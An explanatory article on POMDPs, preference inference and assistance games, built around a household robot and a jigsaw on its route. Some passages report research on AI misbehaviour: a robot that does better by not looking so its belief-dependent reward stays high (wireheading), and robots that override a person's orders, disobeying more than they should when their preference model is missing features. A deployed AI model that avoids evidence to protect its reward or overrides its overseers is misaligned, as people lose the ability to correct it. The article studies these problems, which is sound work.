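# Planning with partially observable models when people care about things the model leaves out

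## POMDPs and the human concerns they leave out

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully see. Operations researchers developed the model, and in the 1990s artificial intelligence researchers adopted it to plan for robots with unreliable wheels and sensors. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) surveys the model's uses in navigation, driving, target search, grasping and work alongside people.

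To use a POMDP, an engineer specifies the states a robot might be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities that connect them, and a reward, which is a number for how good each outcome is. A planning algorithm then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. The model never includes everything that the people around the robot care about. An unmodelled concern is something a person cares about that the robot's states, rewards or list of possible preferences do not represent, and the robot can violate one even when its planner solves the model exactly.

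### Markov decision processes

The POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩:

- S is a finite set of states of the world.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
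- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

In a POMDP, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. This is the Markov property that gives the model its name.

A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its value from a state is the reward the agent expects to collect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

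V_π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) V_π(s′)

An optimal policy has the highest value from every starting state.

A robot drives east or west along a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a goal on square 3. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot one square in the opposite direction. A move into an end wall leaves it where it was. The robot earns 1 for entering the goal, which ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to drive east from squares 1 and 2 and west from square 4. A failed move from square 4 leaves the robot against the wall, so V(4) = 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × V(4), which gives V(4) ≈ 0.99. The same method gives 0.98 for square 2 and 0.87 for square 1, which is two moves from the goal.

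### Hidden state and beliefs

Suppose the robot can detect only whether it is on the goal square. The policy above doesn't help, because the robot cannot tell whether it is on square 1, 2 or 4. A POMDP models this uncertainty. It is a tuple ⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ, b₀⟩, where S, A, T, R and γ are as before, Ω is the set of possible observations, O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′, and b₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state.

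The agent carries a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each next state, given the old belief and the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

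Kaelbling and colleagues work through this calculation for the corridor. The robot starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, and drives east. After the move, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot does not detect the goal, which is on square 3, so that square's probability drops to zero and the others are rescaled, giving 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not detect the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Driving west would now reach the goal with probability 0.68, compared with 0.22 for driving east.

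The robot could instead store its whole history of actions and observations, but it would gain nothing by doing so. By the Markov property the past bears on future rewards only through the present state, and the belief already contains all that the history reveals about the present state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. It allows a planner to treat the POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, with expected reward

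R(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a)

and optimal value

V*(b) = max_a [ R(b, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) V*(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief that follows from b, a and o. For the value of a fixed policy, replace the maximum with the action π(b).

The second term in the brackets makes a robot gather information before it acts. In the tiger problem, a standard teaching example that Lauri and colleagues use, an agent faces two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door with probability 0.85. With no information, opening either door has an expected reward of −45. After one growl from the left, the tiger is there with probability 0.85, and opening the right-hand door still has an expected reward of −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the expected reward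 to about 6.7. The planner chooses to listen, even though listening changes nothing in the world, because the result affects which door is worth opening.

All of this takes the tuple as given. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the planning problem as finding the best behaviour given "a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics and a reward structure. This assumption has not changed much. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on combining language models with POMDP planning, notes that the usual approximate solvers need the model's probabilities or at least a simulator of them.

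### The box and the jigsaw

A household robot has to carry a box to the study. The short route crosses the sitting room and is worth 10. The long route goes through the hall and is worth 7 because it takes more time and battery charge. A half-finished jigsaw lies on the carpet across the short route, but the robot's map shows it as flat floor. If the person minds the robot driving over the jigsaw, the short route is worth −10.

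| Route | Worth in the robot's model | Worth if the person does not mind | Worth if the person minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Long | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The robot's planner has access only to the first column of numbers. The robot may be unsure of things such as its exact position or which lights are on, but as long as none of them affects a route's reward, the expected reward of the short route is Σ_s b(s) × 10 = 10 under every belief b, and that of the long route is 7. The planner therefore always chooses the short route, however many deliveries the robot makes. If the person minds, each delivery leaves them 17 worse off than the long route would, while the robot records a reward of 10. A more exact solver or a sharper position sensor would not help.

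### Four places where a concern can drop out

An engineer could lose the jigsaw at four different points in building the model, and the repair depends on which.

The mildest case is a known feature with an unknown weight. The map marks the jigsaw, and the engineer knows that people may mind the robot driving over it, but not whether this household does. The short route is worth 10 + w, where w is either 0 or −20. The engineer can make w a hidden variable of the POMDP, called a preference parameter, and have the robot estimate it from what the person does. This is the first extension to build, and it doesn't change the mathematics above.

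A feature can also sit in the state with no reward attached. Here the map marks the jigsaw as a low, drivable object, and the reward function has no term for it, which fixes w at exactly zero. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. Its objective implicitly gives the vase no value, so even a tiny gain on the task is enough to justify breaking it. In the jigsaw case the gain is 3. Better perception does not fix this. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without any information that scratches are undesirable.

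If the state has only a handful of features, the engineer can give each one an uncertain weight, which turns this case into the previous one. But a house has thousands of features, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every possible disruption. More generally, the robot can plan cautiously, by avoiding changes that the task does not require or by guarding against the worst case, and it can check whether the person's corrections fit any preference on its list.

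In the jigsaw example, the model's state leaves out the jigsaw, so a clear carpet and a carpet with a jigsaw on it are both represented as "flat floor". A reward function on the model's states has to give both situations the same value, whatever its weights. A side-effect penalty also fails if it measures change in those states, because the floor is still "flat floor" in the model. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) formalizes this gap by having the robot plan with a partial abstraction of an unknown true model, which may contain additional objects, object properties and action effects.

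Missing effects can matter as much as missing objects. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped because seagulls were standing in the street. Everybody wanted the cars to avoid hitting obstacles, but their model left out the fact that edging forward scares birds away. Models can also leave out actions. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops the assumption in traditional MDPs that the decision maker knows all the states and actions. The repair for a missing feature is to add states, actions or goals while the robot is operating.

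The remaining omission concerns the robot's beliefs or conduct, and it can occur even when the state is complete. Suppose the map can show jigsaws, and the person wants the robot to stay out of the sitting room unless it is at least 95% sure that the floor is clear. Let p be the robot's probability that something is lying there. Since R(b, a) is an average over states, the reward for entering is a straight-line function of p. The person's rule needs a reward that stays level up to p = 0.05 and then drops, which a straight line cannot do. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues introduced the ρ-POMDP, a variant in which the reward can be a function of the belief itself. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, states that an ordinary POMDP is the special case of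 a ρ-POMDP in which the reward is linear in the belief. ρ-POMDPs also cover privacy, where the aim is to keep uncertainty high.

Rewards that depend on beliefs can give an agent a reason to avoid information. With ordinary rewards, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman note in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, an agent cannot gain by deluding itself that it is in a good state, because its beliefs follow from the model. But suppose the 95% rule is written as a penalty that lowers the reward for the short route from 10 to −10 whenever p exceeds 0.05. A robot with p = 0.04 can enter and collect 10. If it first takes a perfect look, it finds something 4% of the time and must take the long route, which lowers its expected total to 9.88, so it does better not to look. Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial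 Observability*, warn that rewards on beliefs can lead to wireheading, in which an agent raises its reward by tampering with whatever produces the reward. They write the person's preferences as threshold rules on the belief and leave the objective in terms of the true state.

State rewards can also fail to capture preferences about conduct. Suppose the robot passes through the hall and then the landing, and the person is happy for it to keep left in both or right in both but finds switching sides unnerving. If one reward depends on the side it takes in the hall and another on the side it takes on the landing, the totals for left–left and right–right have the same sum as the totals for left–right and right–left. The rewards therefore can't rank both consistent plans above both inconsistent ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows more generally that, for each of three ways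 of specifying a task, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward function captures. An engineer can fix the hall example by adding "side taken in the hall" to the state. Doing this for every preference about conduct means storing more and more of the history, which Araya-López and colleagues reject because the number of states explodes. Formalisms for preferences about beliefs and visible behaviour address this omission directly.

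### Why hidden state does not cover an omission

A POMDP can represent uncertainty only about possibilities included in its model. In the tiger problem, the agent does not know whether the tiger is on the left or the right, but the model includes both possibilities and gives each a probability, a reward for opening each door and a chance of producing a growl from either side. The robot's model does not include the jigsaw, so the POMDP cannot treat it as one more thing the robot is uncertain about.

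Suppose the engineer does list it, as a hidden variable for whether the person minds, but is confident that nobody would and sets the probability to 0. The person shouts. Say that a shout has probability 0.99 if they mind and 0.01 if they do not. Bayes' rule multiplies 0 by 0.99 and gets 0, and it would get 0 after a thousand shouts. Starting from 0.01 instead, the same rule gives 0.5 after one shout and 0.99 after two. (A POMDP belief can rise from zero when the state itself changes: square 3 of the corridor began at 0 and reached 0.333 before the robot checked for the goal. That probability came from the robot's movement. A fixed fact about what a person wants has no such route upward.)

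A possibility missing from a model is harder to correct for than one given probability zero. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, separates lacking information about an event from lacking any conception of it, and shows how the two differ in behaviour. An agent that gives the jigsaw probability 0 gives a clear floor probability 1, and will bet on it. For an agent unaware of the jigsaw, neither the jigsaw nor its absence affects any choice. Changing the 0 to 0.01 corrects the first agent's model, but the second agent's model needs new states, with their own transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, say that Bayesian learning constrains an agent's probabilities over a given space of possibilities, whereas becoming aware of something new revises the space. This revision can split an old possibility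 in two, as when "flat floor" becomes "bare carpet" and "carpet with jigsaw", or add a possibility that the old list did not cover.

The robot's planner gains nothing by looking for concerns the model leaves out. In the tiger problem, listening is worthwhile because the answer can change which door to open. If the robot in the jigsaw model could ask "Is this route all right?" for a reward of −1, no answer would change the value of either route, so asking would have a value of exactly −1 and an optimal planner would never ask. The belief discards evidence for the same reason. It is a sufficient statistic for the states in the model, and a wince from the person as the robot nears the carpet is not evidence about any of them.

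Evidence about a concern the model leaves out may also distort its estimates of the concerns it includes. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that learns what a person wants from demonstrations and pushes. In one scenario, the person wants cups kept close to the table, but the robot's possible objectives include the table only as something not to hit. Methods that keep a full probability distribution over objectives still fail here, because they treat each push as evidence about which listed objective is correct and don't allow for the possibility that none is.

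Enlarging the list helps, but Bobu and colleagues caution that even a complex set of objectives may not include the right one, and that refitting the set to each new human input risks overfitting to the latest. Treating the person's preferences as hidden does not solve the problem either. Assistance games do this by having a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows, but Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that existing versions assume fixed, predefined preferences. A last resort would be to add a catch-all entry, "the person minds something else", with a small probability. Bayes' rule could then raise that probability, but only if the engineer can specify how likely each shout or push is when the cause is something nobody has thought of. The planner could act on the entry only if it also had a figure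 for how bad that something is.

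## Adding a person's preferences to the hidden state

When the map marks the jigsaw and the only unknown is how much weight the person gives it, the engineer can add this weight to the hidden state as a preference parameter θ. The robot then estimates θ much as it estimates its own position.

### A POMDP with θ in its state

Each state becomes a pair (s, θ), where s is the state of the world and θ selects one reward function from a family that the engineer has written down. The set Θ of values that θ can take is the robot's hypothesis space. In the jigsaw household Θ has two members, "minds" and "does not mind", which set the weight w on crossing the jigsaw to −20 and 0. The rest of the tuple changes to match:

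- Transitions: T((s, θ), a, (s′, θ′)) equals T(s, a, s′) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise. The robot's actions change the world but not the preference.
- Rewards: R((s, θ), a) = R(s, a; θ).
- Observations: besides its sensor readings, the robot observes what the person does. She takes action a_H with probability π_H(a_H | s, θ).
- Starting belief: b₀ now includes a prior over θ.

When the robot can see s, Bayes' rule reduces to

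b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π_H(a_H | s, θ),

where ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

This is still an ordinary POMDP, so any POMDP algorithm applies in principle. But the engineer must also supply the set Θ, a prior over it, a reward function for each member, and a model π_H of how the person behaves under each preference. The model π_H is the hardest of these to obtain, and the formalisms below differ mainly in where they get it.

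*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) builds this POMDP for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby. The state holds the arm's joint positions and velocities together with θ, a list of weights on features of the task such as the mug's height. Conventional controllers treat a push from the person as a disturbance, and the arm returns to its planned path once she lets go. In the POMDP the push is an observation about θ, because she would not have pushed if the planned motion had suited her. The reward also includes a penalty for the person's effort, so the arm does better if it learns fast enough that she rarely has to intervene. But people push imprecisely. A push meant to lower the mug may also tilt it, and an arm that learns from every aspect of the push would then learn a preference she doesn't have.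 Losey and colleagues therefore let each push update only the weight of the feature that the person was most likely trying to correct.

In the jigsaw example, let p be the probability that the person minds. The short route then has an expected reward of 10 − 20p and the long route 7, so the robot should take the short route only if p is below 0.15. More generally, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that has finished learning and now acts alone should choose the plan with the highest expected reward under the average θ in its belief. While the robot can still learn, a plan that gathers evidence first may do better.

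### The Boltzmann observation model

Someone who minds will usually walk round the jigsaw, but people also take detours for no reason and step on things they care about. A common way to allow for this is to treat the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

π_H(a_H | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a_H; θ)) / Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

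Here Q(s, a_H; θ) is the total reward she can expect, given preference θ, if she takes a_H in state s and acts well afterwards. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows, she becomes almost certain to choose the best option.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the person minds, and then sees her walk to the study through the hall, around the jigsaw. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that her routes have the same values as the robot's. The long route is worth 7, and the short one is worth −10 if she minds and 10 if she does not.

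- If she minds, she goes round with probability exp(3.5) / (exp(3.5) + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.9998.
- If she does not mind, she goes round with probability exp(3.5) / (exp(3.5) + exp(5)) ≈ 0.18.

The new belief that she minds is

(0.2 × 0.9998) / (0.2 × 0.9998 + 0.8 × 0.18) ≈ 0.58.

It remains well short of certainty because someone who does not mind loses only 3 by taking the long way, and at this β she would still do so 18% of the time.

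The detour does not change the robot's plan, since 0.2 was already above the threshold of 0.15. If she had walked straight across, the belief would have dropped to about 0.00006 and the short route would have been safe to take. Before she sets off, the robot gives this outcome a probability of 0.65, so it can expect about 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 7 ≈ 9 if it waits and watches, compared with 7 if it leaves at once. Waiting is therefore worth nearly 2, minus any penalty for the delay. When the model left out the jigsaw, the same calculation gave information about the person a value of zero.

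The strength of the evidence depends heavily on β:

| β | Probability of a detour if she does not mind | Belief that she minds, after one detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

An engineer cannot copy a value of β from another robot, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Papers also differ in notation, and some divide by β, so a larger value means more mistakes.

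Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations in which teachers demonstrated paths on a grid to a robot that inferred their reward function. They varied β, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the demonstrations to be, and measured how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true θ. The loss was smallest at an intermediate β. At low settings, the robot learned almost nothing from a demonstration. At high settings, many values of θ led the robot to expect the same best path, so it could not tell them apart from the demonstration.

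The update also treats each choice as independent evidence. A second detour would raise the belief from 0.58 to 0.88, if the two choices are independent given θ. If she goes through the hall every morning to pick up the post, ten detours are hardly better evidence than one, but the update would count each one separately.

### Hidden-goal MDPs

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, study assistants such as a desktop program that predicts which folder a user is looking for and offers short cuts to it. They use the hidden-goal MDP, a model that Fern and Tadepalli (2010) had introduced. It is a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩:

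- S is the set of world states and G is a finite set of goals, which plays the part of Θ.
- A holds the person's actions and A′ the assistant's, which usually include doing nothing.
- T and R are the transition and reward functions, and both may depend on the goal.
- π is the person's policy, which gives a probability for each of her actions in each state under each goal.
- I_S and I_G are the distributions of the starting state and the goal.

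Only the goal is hidden. The assistant sees the world state and everything the person does, and the two take turns. This is like having |G| separate MDPs with the same states, one for each goal. Each episode takes place entirely in one of them, and the assistant starts without knowing which.

This model treats the person's behaviour as part of the environment, so she makes no decisions in it. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2006) explain that when the assistant does nothing, the transition function draws an action for the person from π and applies it to the world. The assistant then observes that action. A hidden-goal MDP is thus a POMDP in which part of the state is visible and the hidden part never changes during an episode.

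The person's policy π need not be optimal, but the assistant's designer seldom knows what it is. In both papers, the assistant starts with a Boltzmann-rational model of the person, calculated from how well she could do without help. It then adjusts the model as it observes her.

Assuming that a person's goal stays fixed is also a simplification. The 2006 paper reports experiments in which twelve people worked with an assistant in game-like environments. The researchers assigned the goals because, in earlier informal trials, people who chose their own had changed their minds midway. An engineer can allow for such changes by giving θ a small probability of switching at each step. The belief about θ then never becomes completely certain, and older evidence gradually counts for less.

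### Supervision POMDPs

A person may also give orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines the supervision POMDP as a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, R, T, P₀, γ⟩, where P₀ is the joint distribution of the starting state and θ. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with θ as the weights. At each step the person orders the robot to take an action in A, and the robot then takes that action or a different one from A. The robot sees the world state and the order, and only θ is hidden from it.

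Only the robot acts on the world. The person's orders follow a fixed rule that depends on the state and θ, and they affect the outcome only through what the robot learns from them. This is again a POMDP, though an unusual one because the observations include the names of the robot's own actions.

If the person gives orders with β = 0.5, an order to take the long route raises the robot's belief that she minds from 0.2 to 0.58, as the detour did. An order to take the short route is much stronger evidence, and the robot would disregard it only if it had been more than about 99.86% sure beforehand that she minds. With β = 0.1, meaning a more error-prone person, the robot would disregard that order if it had been more than about 40% sure. How readily the robot overrides the person therefore depends heavily on the error rate it assumes.

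Milli and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which each step's state is independent of the last. They prove that the best robot always obeys a perfectly rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying, since it can infer from her past orders what she is trying to achieve. In their notation β divides the value, so a larger β means a less rational person, the reverse of the convention used here.

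### Assistance games

In hidden-goal MDPs and supervision POMDPs, the person follows a fixed rule and does not adapt to the robot's learning. But real people do adapt, and someone who knows the robot is watching may walk round the jigsaw with exaggerated care. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) model this by making the person a decision maker too. They call their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though it is now usually called an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which scales these models up to large problems, credits Fern and colleagues with introducing assistance games, while other authors date them to the 2016 paper.

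An assistance game is a tuple ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The person chooses actions from A_H and the robot from A_R. At each step, both see the world state, act, and see what the other did. The next state depends on both actions. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), but only the person knows θ. Both know P₀, and hence the prior over θ.

Unlike a standard POMDP, this model has two decision makers with different information. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximize the shared reward. Because both players receive this reward, the person gains by teaching the other player, without a separate reward for doing so.

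Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, for a joint total of 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, her output is worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. Her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the total rises by about 4. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was maximising only her own output would conclude from one of each that θ was exactly 0.5.

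### Reducing an assistance game to a POMDP

A decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a problem in which several agents share a reward but see different things. Dec-POMDPs are much harder than POMDPs because each agent generally has to reason about what the others have seen. An assistance game avoids most of this difficulty because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to convert the game into a single-agent POMDP, with a method from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012).

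1. Separate the shared information from the private. Both players see the world state and each other's actions. Only the person sees θ.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the shared information and plans for both players. Since the robot has no private information, the coordinator can simply assign it an action a_R.
3. The coordinator can't assign the person an action, because the right one depends on θ. Instead it gives her a decision rule δ, which lists an action for every θ in Θ. She applies it to her own θ and does δ(θ).
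4. Write down the coordinator's POMDP. Its states are the pairs (s, θ), and its actions are the pairs (δ, a_R). The reward is R(s, δ(θ), a_R; θ), the next world state has probability T(s′ | s, δ(θ), a_R), and θ stays fixed. The observations are the new world state and the person's action.
5. Update the belief. The coordinator knows δ, so when the person does a_H it eliminates every θ for which δ(θ) ≠ a_H and rescales the probabilities of the rest.
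6. Convert the solution back into two policies. The robot works through the coordinator's plan and performs a_R, and the person works through the same plan and performs δ(θ). Conversely, any pair of policies corresponds to some coordinator plan, because the coordinator can always choose the δ that lists what the person's policy would do for each θ. The best plan for the coordinator is therefore also the best pair of policies.

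The coordinator's POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and the robot needs to track only the world state and its belief about θ.

In the jigsaw example, let the person walk to the study first while the robot waits. The robot then delivers the box. She has two actions and there are two possible preferences, so there are four rules. With a prior of 0.2 that she minds, and without discounting, they compare as follows:

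| Rule for the person | Her walk | The robot's delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round if she minds, across if not | 9.4 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| Always round | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Across if she minds, round if not | 3.6 | 9.4 | 13 |
| Always across | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The coordinator picks the top rule. The reverse rule would give the robot just as much information, but she would walk the wrong way every time. Under the top rule, a detour raises the robot's belief that she minds from 0.2 to 1. Under the Boltzmann model, the same detour raises it only to 0.58, because a detour proves that she minds only if she is certain to follow the rule.

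The number of rules is |A_H|^|Θ|, so twenty possible preferences give over a million rules even with two actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to plan without enumerating them. The reduction also depends on θ being the only private information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a version in which the person, too, sees only part of the world, for instance because she is in the study and can't see the sitting room. That version is as hard to solve as a general two-player Dec-POMDP.

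### When the person's behaviour depends on the robot's

In step 6, the person has to carry out a plan that a computer has worked out for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players like this is "clearly infeasible in reality". A robot in a real house has to predict what she will do unprompted, and her behaviour depends on what she expects from the robot. For example, she leaves the plates if she thinks it will clear the table. The robot therefore needs a model of her to choose its best plan, but that model is accurate only if it accounts for how she responds to the plan.

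In Malik and colleagues' cooking example, a person and a robot each prepare one ingredient, or none, per turn. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot doesn't know which. If she acts as though she were alone, she might start with bread or meat for either dish, and the robot often learns little. In the joint solution, described by Hadfield-Menell (2021) in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich. The pause wastes a move, but the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. A robot that expected her to act as though she were alone would take the pause for a mistake. Hadfield-Menell also points out that a game can have several equally good solutions in which the robot interprets the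 same action in opposite ways, so two players who have settled on different solutions will systematically misunderstand each other.

You, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, break the circle by asking what the person would do if she could also control the robot. They do this separately for each reward function she might have:

1. Pretend that the person chooses both players' actions and sees both players' observations. This is a POMDP with one agent, and an ordinary solver gives the value Q(b, a_H, a_R) of every pair of actions at every belief b.
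2. Take away her control of the robot. Give each pair of actions a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T plays the part of 1/β. For each of her actions, add up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. The sums give the probability that she takes each action.
3. Store the resulting behaviour as a finite-state controller. This is a small graph in which each node holds probabilities for her next action, and what she does and sees determines which node comes next.

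You et al. then merge the controllers for all the reward functions into one, weighting each by the prior probability of its reward function. The robot plans in a POMDP whose state consists of the world state, the robot's latest observation and the person's current controller node. Each node belongs to one reward function, so the hidden node also determines θ.

The test used a simulated 4 × 3 grid. The person and the robot had to repair two broken devices together, and the robot had to maintain a third. The person preferred to start with either the left or the right broken device, and the robot gave each possibility a probability of 0.5. The job needed 15 steps. At a temperature of 0.3, controllers with up to 100 nodes covered 22 steps of behaviour for one preference and 18 for the other. With a limit of 50 nodes, the controller for the left preference covered only 13. When the controllers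 were large enough, the robot completed the repairs and the maintenance despite not knowing the preference at the start.

The solution is biased because the imagined person plans the actions of both herself and the robot, and so expects the robot to do what she would have chosen for it. Someone who has learned to expect little from the robot will behave differently, perhaps by not waiting for it at a device that takes two to operate. The softmax in step 2 allows for random mistakes, but not for consistent distrust.

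In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) start by assuming the opposite, that the person ignores the robot. They model a robot that interprets every action as coming from such a person, then a person who anticipates how that robot will react. The robot they deploy interprets actions as coming from this second person.

Their example shows why it is not enough to stop at the robot that assumes a solitary person. A person and a robot are building one of two block shapes. At this point shape A needs a block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2. She places a block at the side. A solitary, perfectly rational builder would do this with probability 1 for A and 1/2 for B, so the belief in A rises to

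0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33.

The robot still favours B and puts a block on top, which spoils A. The person would also have spoiled A by putting a block on top herself. Whenever the prior for A is below 1/3, she cannot stop this robot from building B. The robot that Lazarski and Fisac deploy reasons that someone who wanted B would have made that clear by placing a block on top, so it takes a block at the side to mean A. They prove that this short chain of models is enough to reach a best joint solution for a certain class of games, but the approach relies on the person choosing her actions to be informative.

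### Reading a stated objective

People also say what they want, and a robot can treat an instruction like any other human action by estimating how likely the person would be to give it under each value of θ. Hadfield-Menell's thesis applies this idea to reward functions, with the robot treating a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the environments the designer had in mind when writing it.

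Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that the robot also needs to consider what the person believed it would do. They describe the task both as it is for the robot and as the person imagines it, and the two versions may differ in the robot's actions and their effects. The person's wishes are expectations that limit how often the robot visits certain states. For example, she might expect the robot to spend no time on the jigsaw. She chooses a reward function that would lead the robot to meet all her expectations in the version she imagines. The reward function is misspecified if some plan that is optimal in the real version breaks an expectation. A plan is expectation-aligned if it meets all of them in the real version.

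For example, the person tells the robot, "Take the quickest way to the study." She thinks it cannot climb over the edge of the carpet, so she expects it to go through the hall and has no reason to mention the jigsaw. Her instruction would be sensible if she were right about the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may leave out states they wrongly believe to be impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

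Some made-up probabilities illustrate the effect on the robot's belief. Suppose the robot has seen one detour and believes with probability 0.58 that she minds. Someone who does not mind says "the quickest way" with probability 0.5, and someone who minds and knows that the robot can cross the carpet says it with probability 0.05. If the robot assumes she knows it can cross the carpet, the instruction lowers its belief to 0.12, below the threshold of 0.15, and it drives over the jigsaw. Now suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to her thinking that it will use the hall, in which case she says "the quickest way" with probability 0.5 even if she minds. The instruction then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32 if she minds. The belief falls only to 0.47, and the robot takes the long route.

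Mechergui and Sreedharan's own algorithm doesn't calculate such a belief. It uses linear programming to work out from the stated reward which expectations the person might have, and then queries her.

They also doubt that there is always a true reward function to find. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and can do nothing further in either state. The person has the switches mixed up, so any reward function she would approve makes the agent press the unsafe one. Her expectation that the agent ends up safe is correct both in the real task and in the task as she understands it, so the robot should try to recover that expectation. The example depends on rewards being attached to actions, because no actions remain once the agent has reached an end state. If she could attach a reward to arriving in the safe state,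 the same reward function would work in both versions of the task. The difficulty is therefore real for an engineer who writes the reward function in terms of actions, but milder for one who can reward outcomes directly.

### The true θ has to be on the list

All the models that infer θ need the set of possibilities in advance. Fern et al. give the assistant a finite set of goals. You et al. give the robot a finite set of reward functions, each with its own model of the person. In an assistance game, both players know Θ and the prior over it before they start. More recent work keeps this assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference change from round to round, but only within a fixed set of N possibilities. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10^400 possible values of θ, but they are all variations on a structure that the designers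 chose.

The guarantees also depend on which features θ includes. Milli and colleagues show that their robot eventually performs as well as if it knew θ, provided the prior gives the true θ some probability. They find that the robot disobeys more often than it should when θ is missing features.

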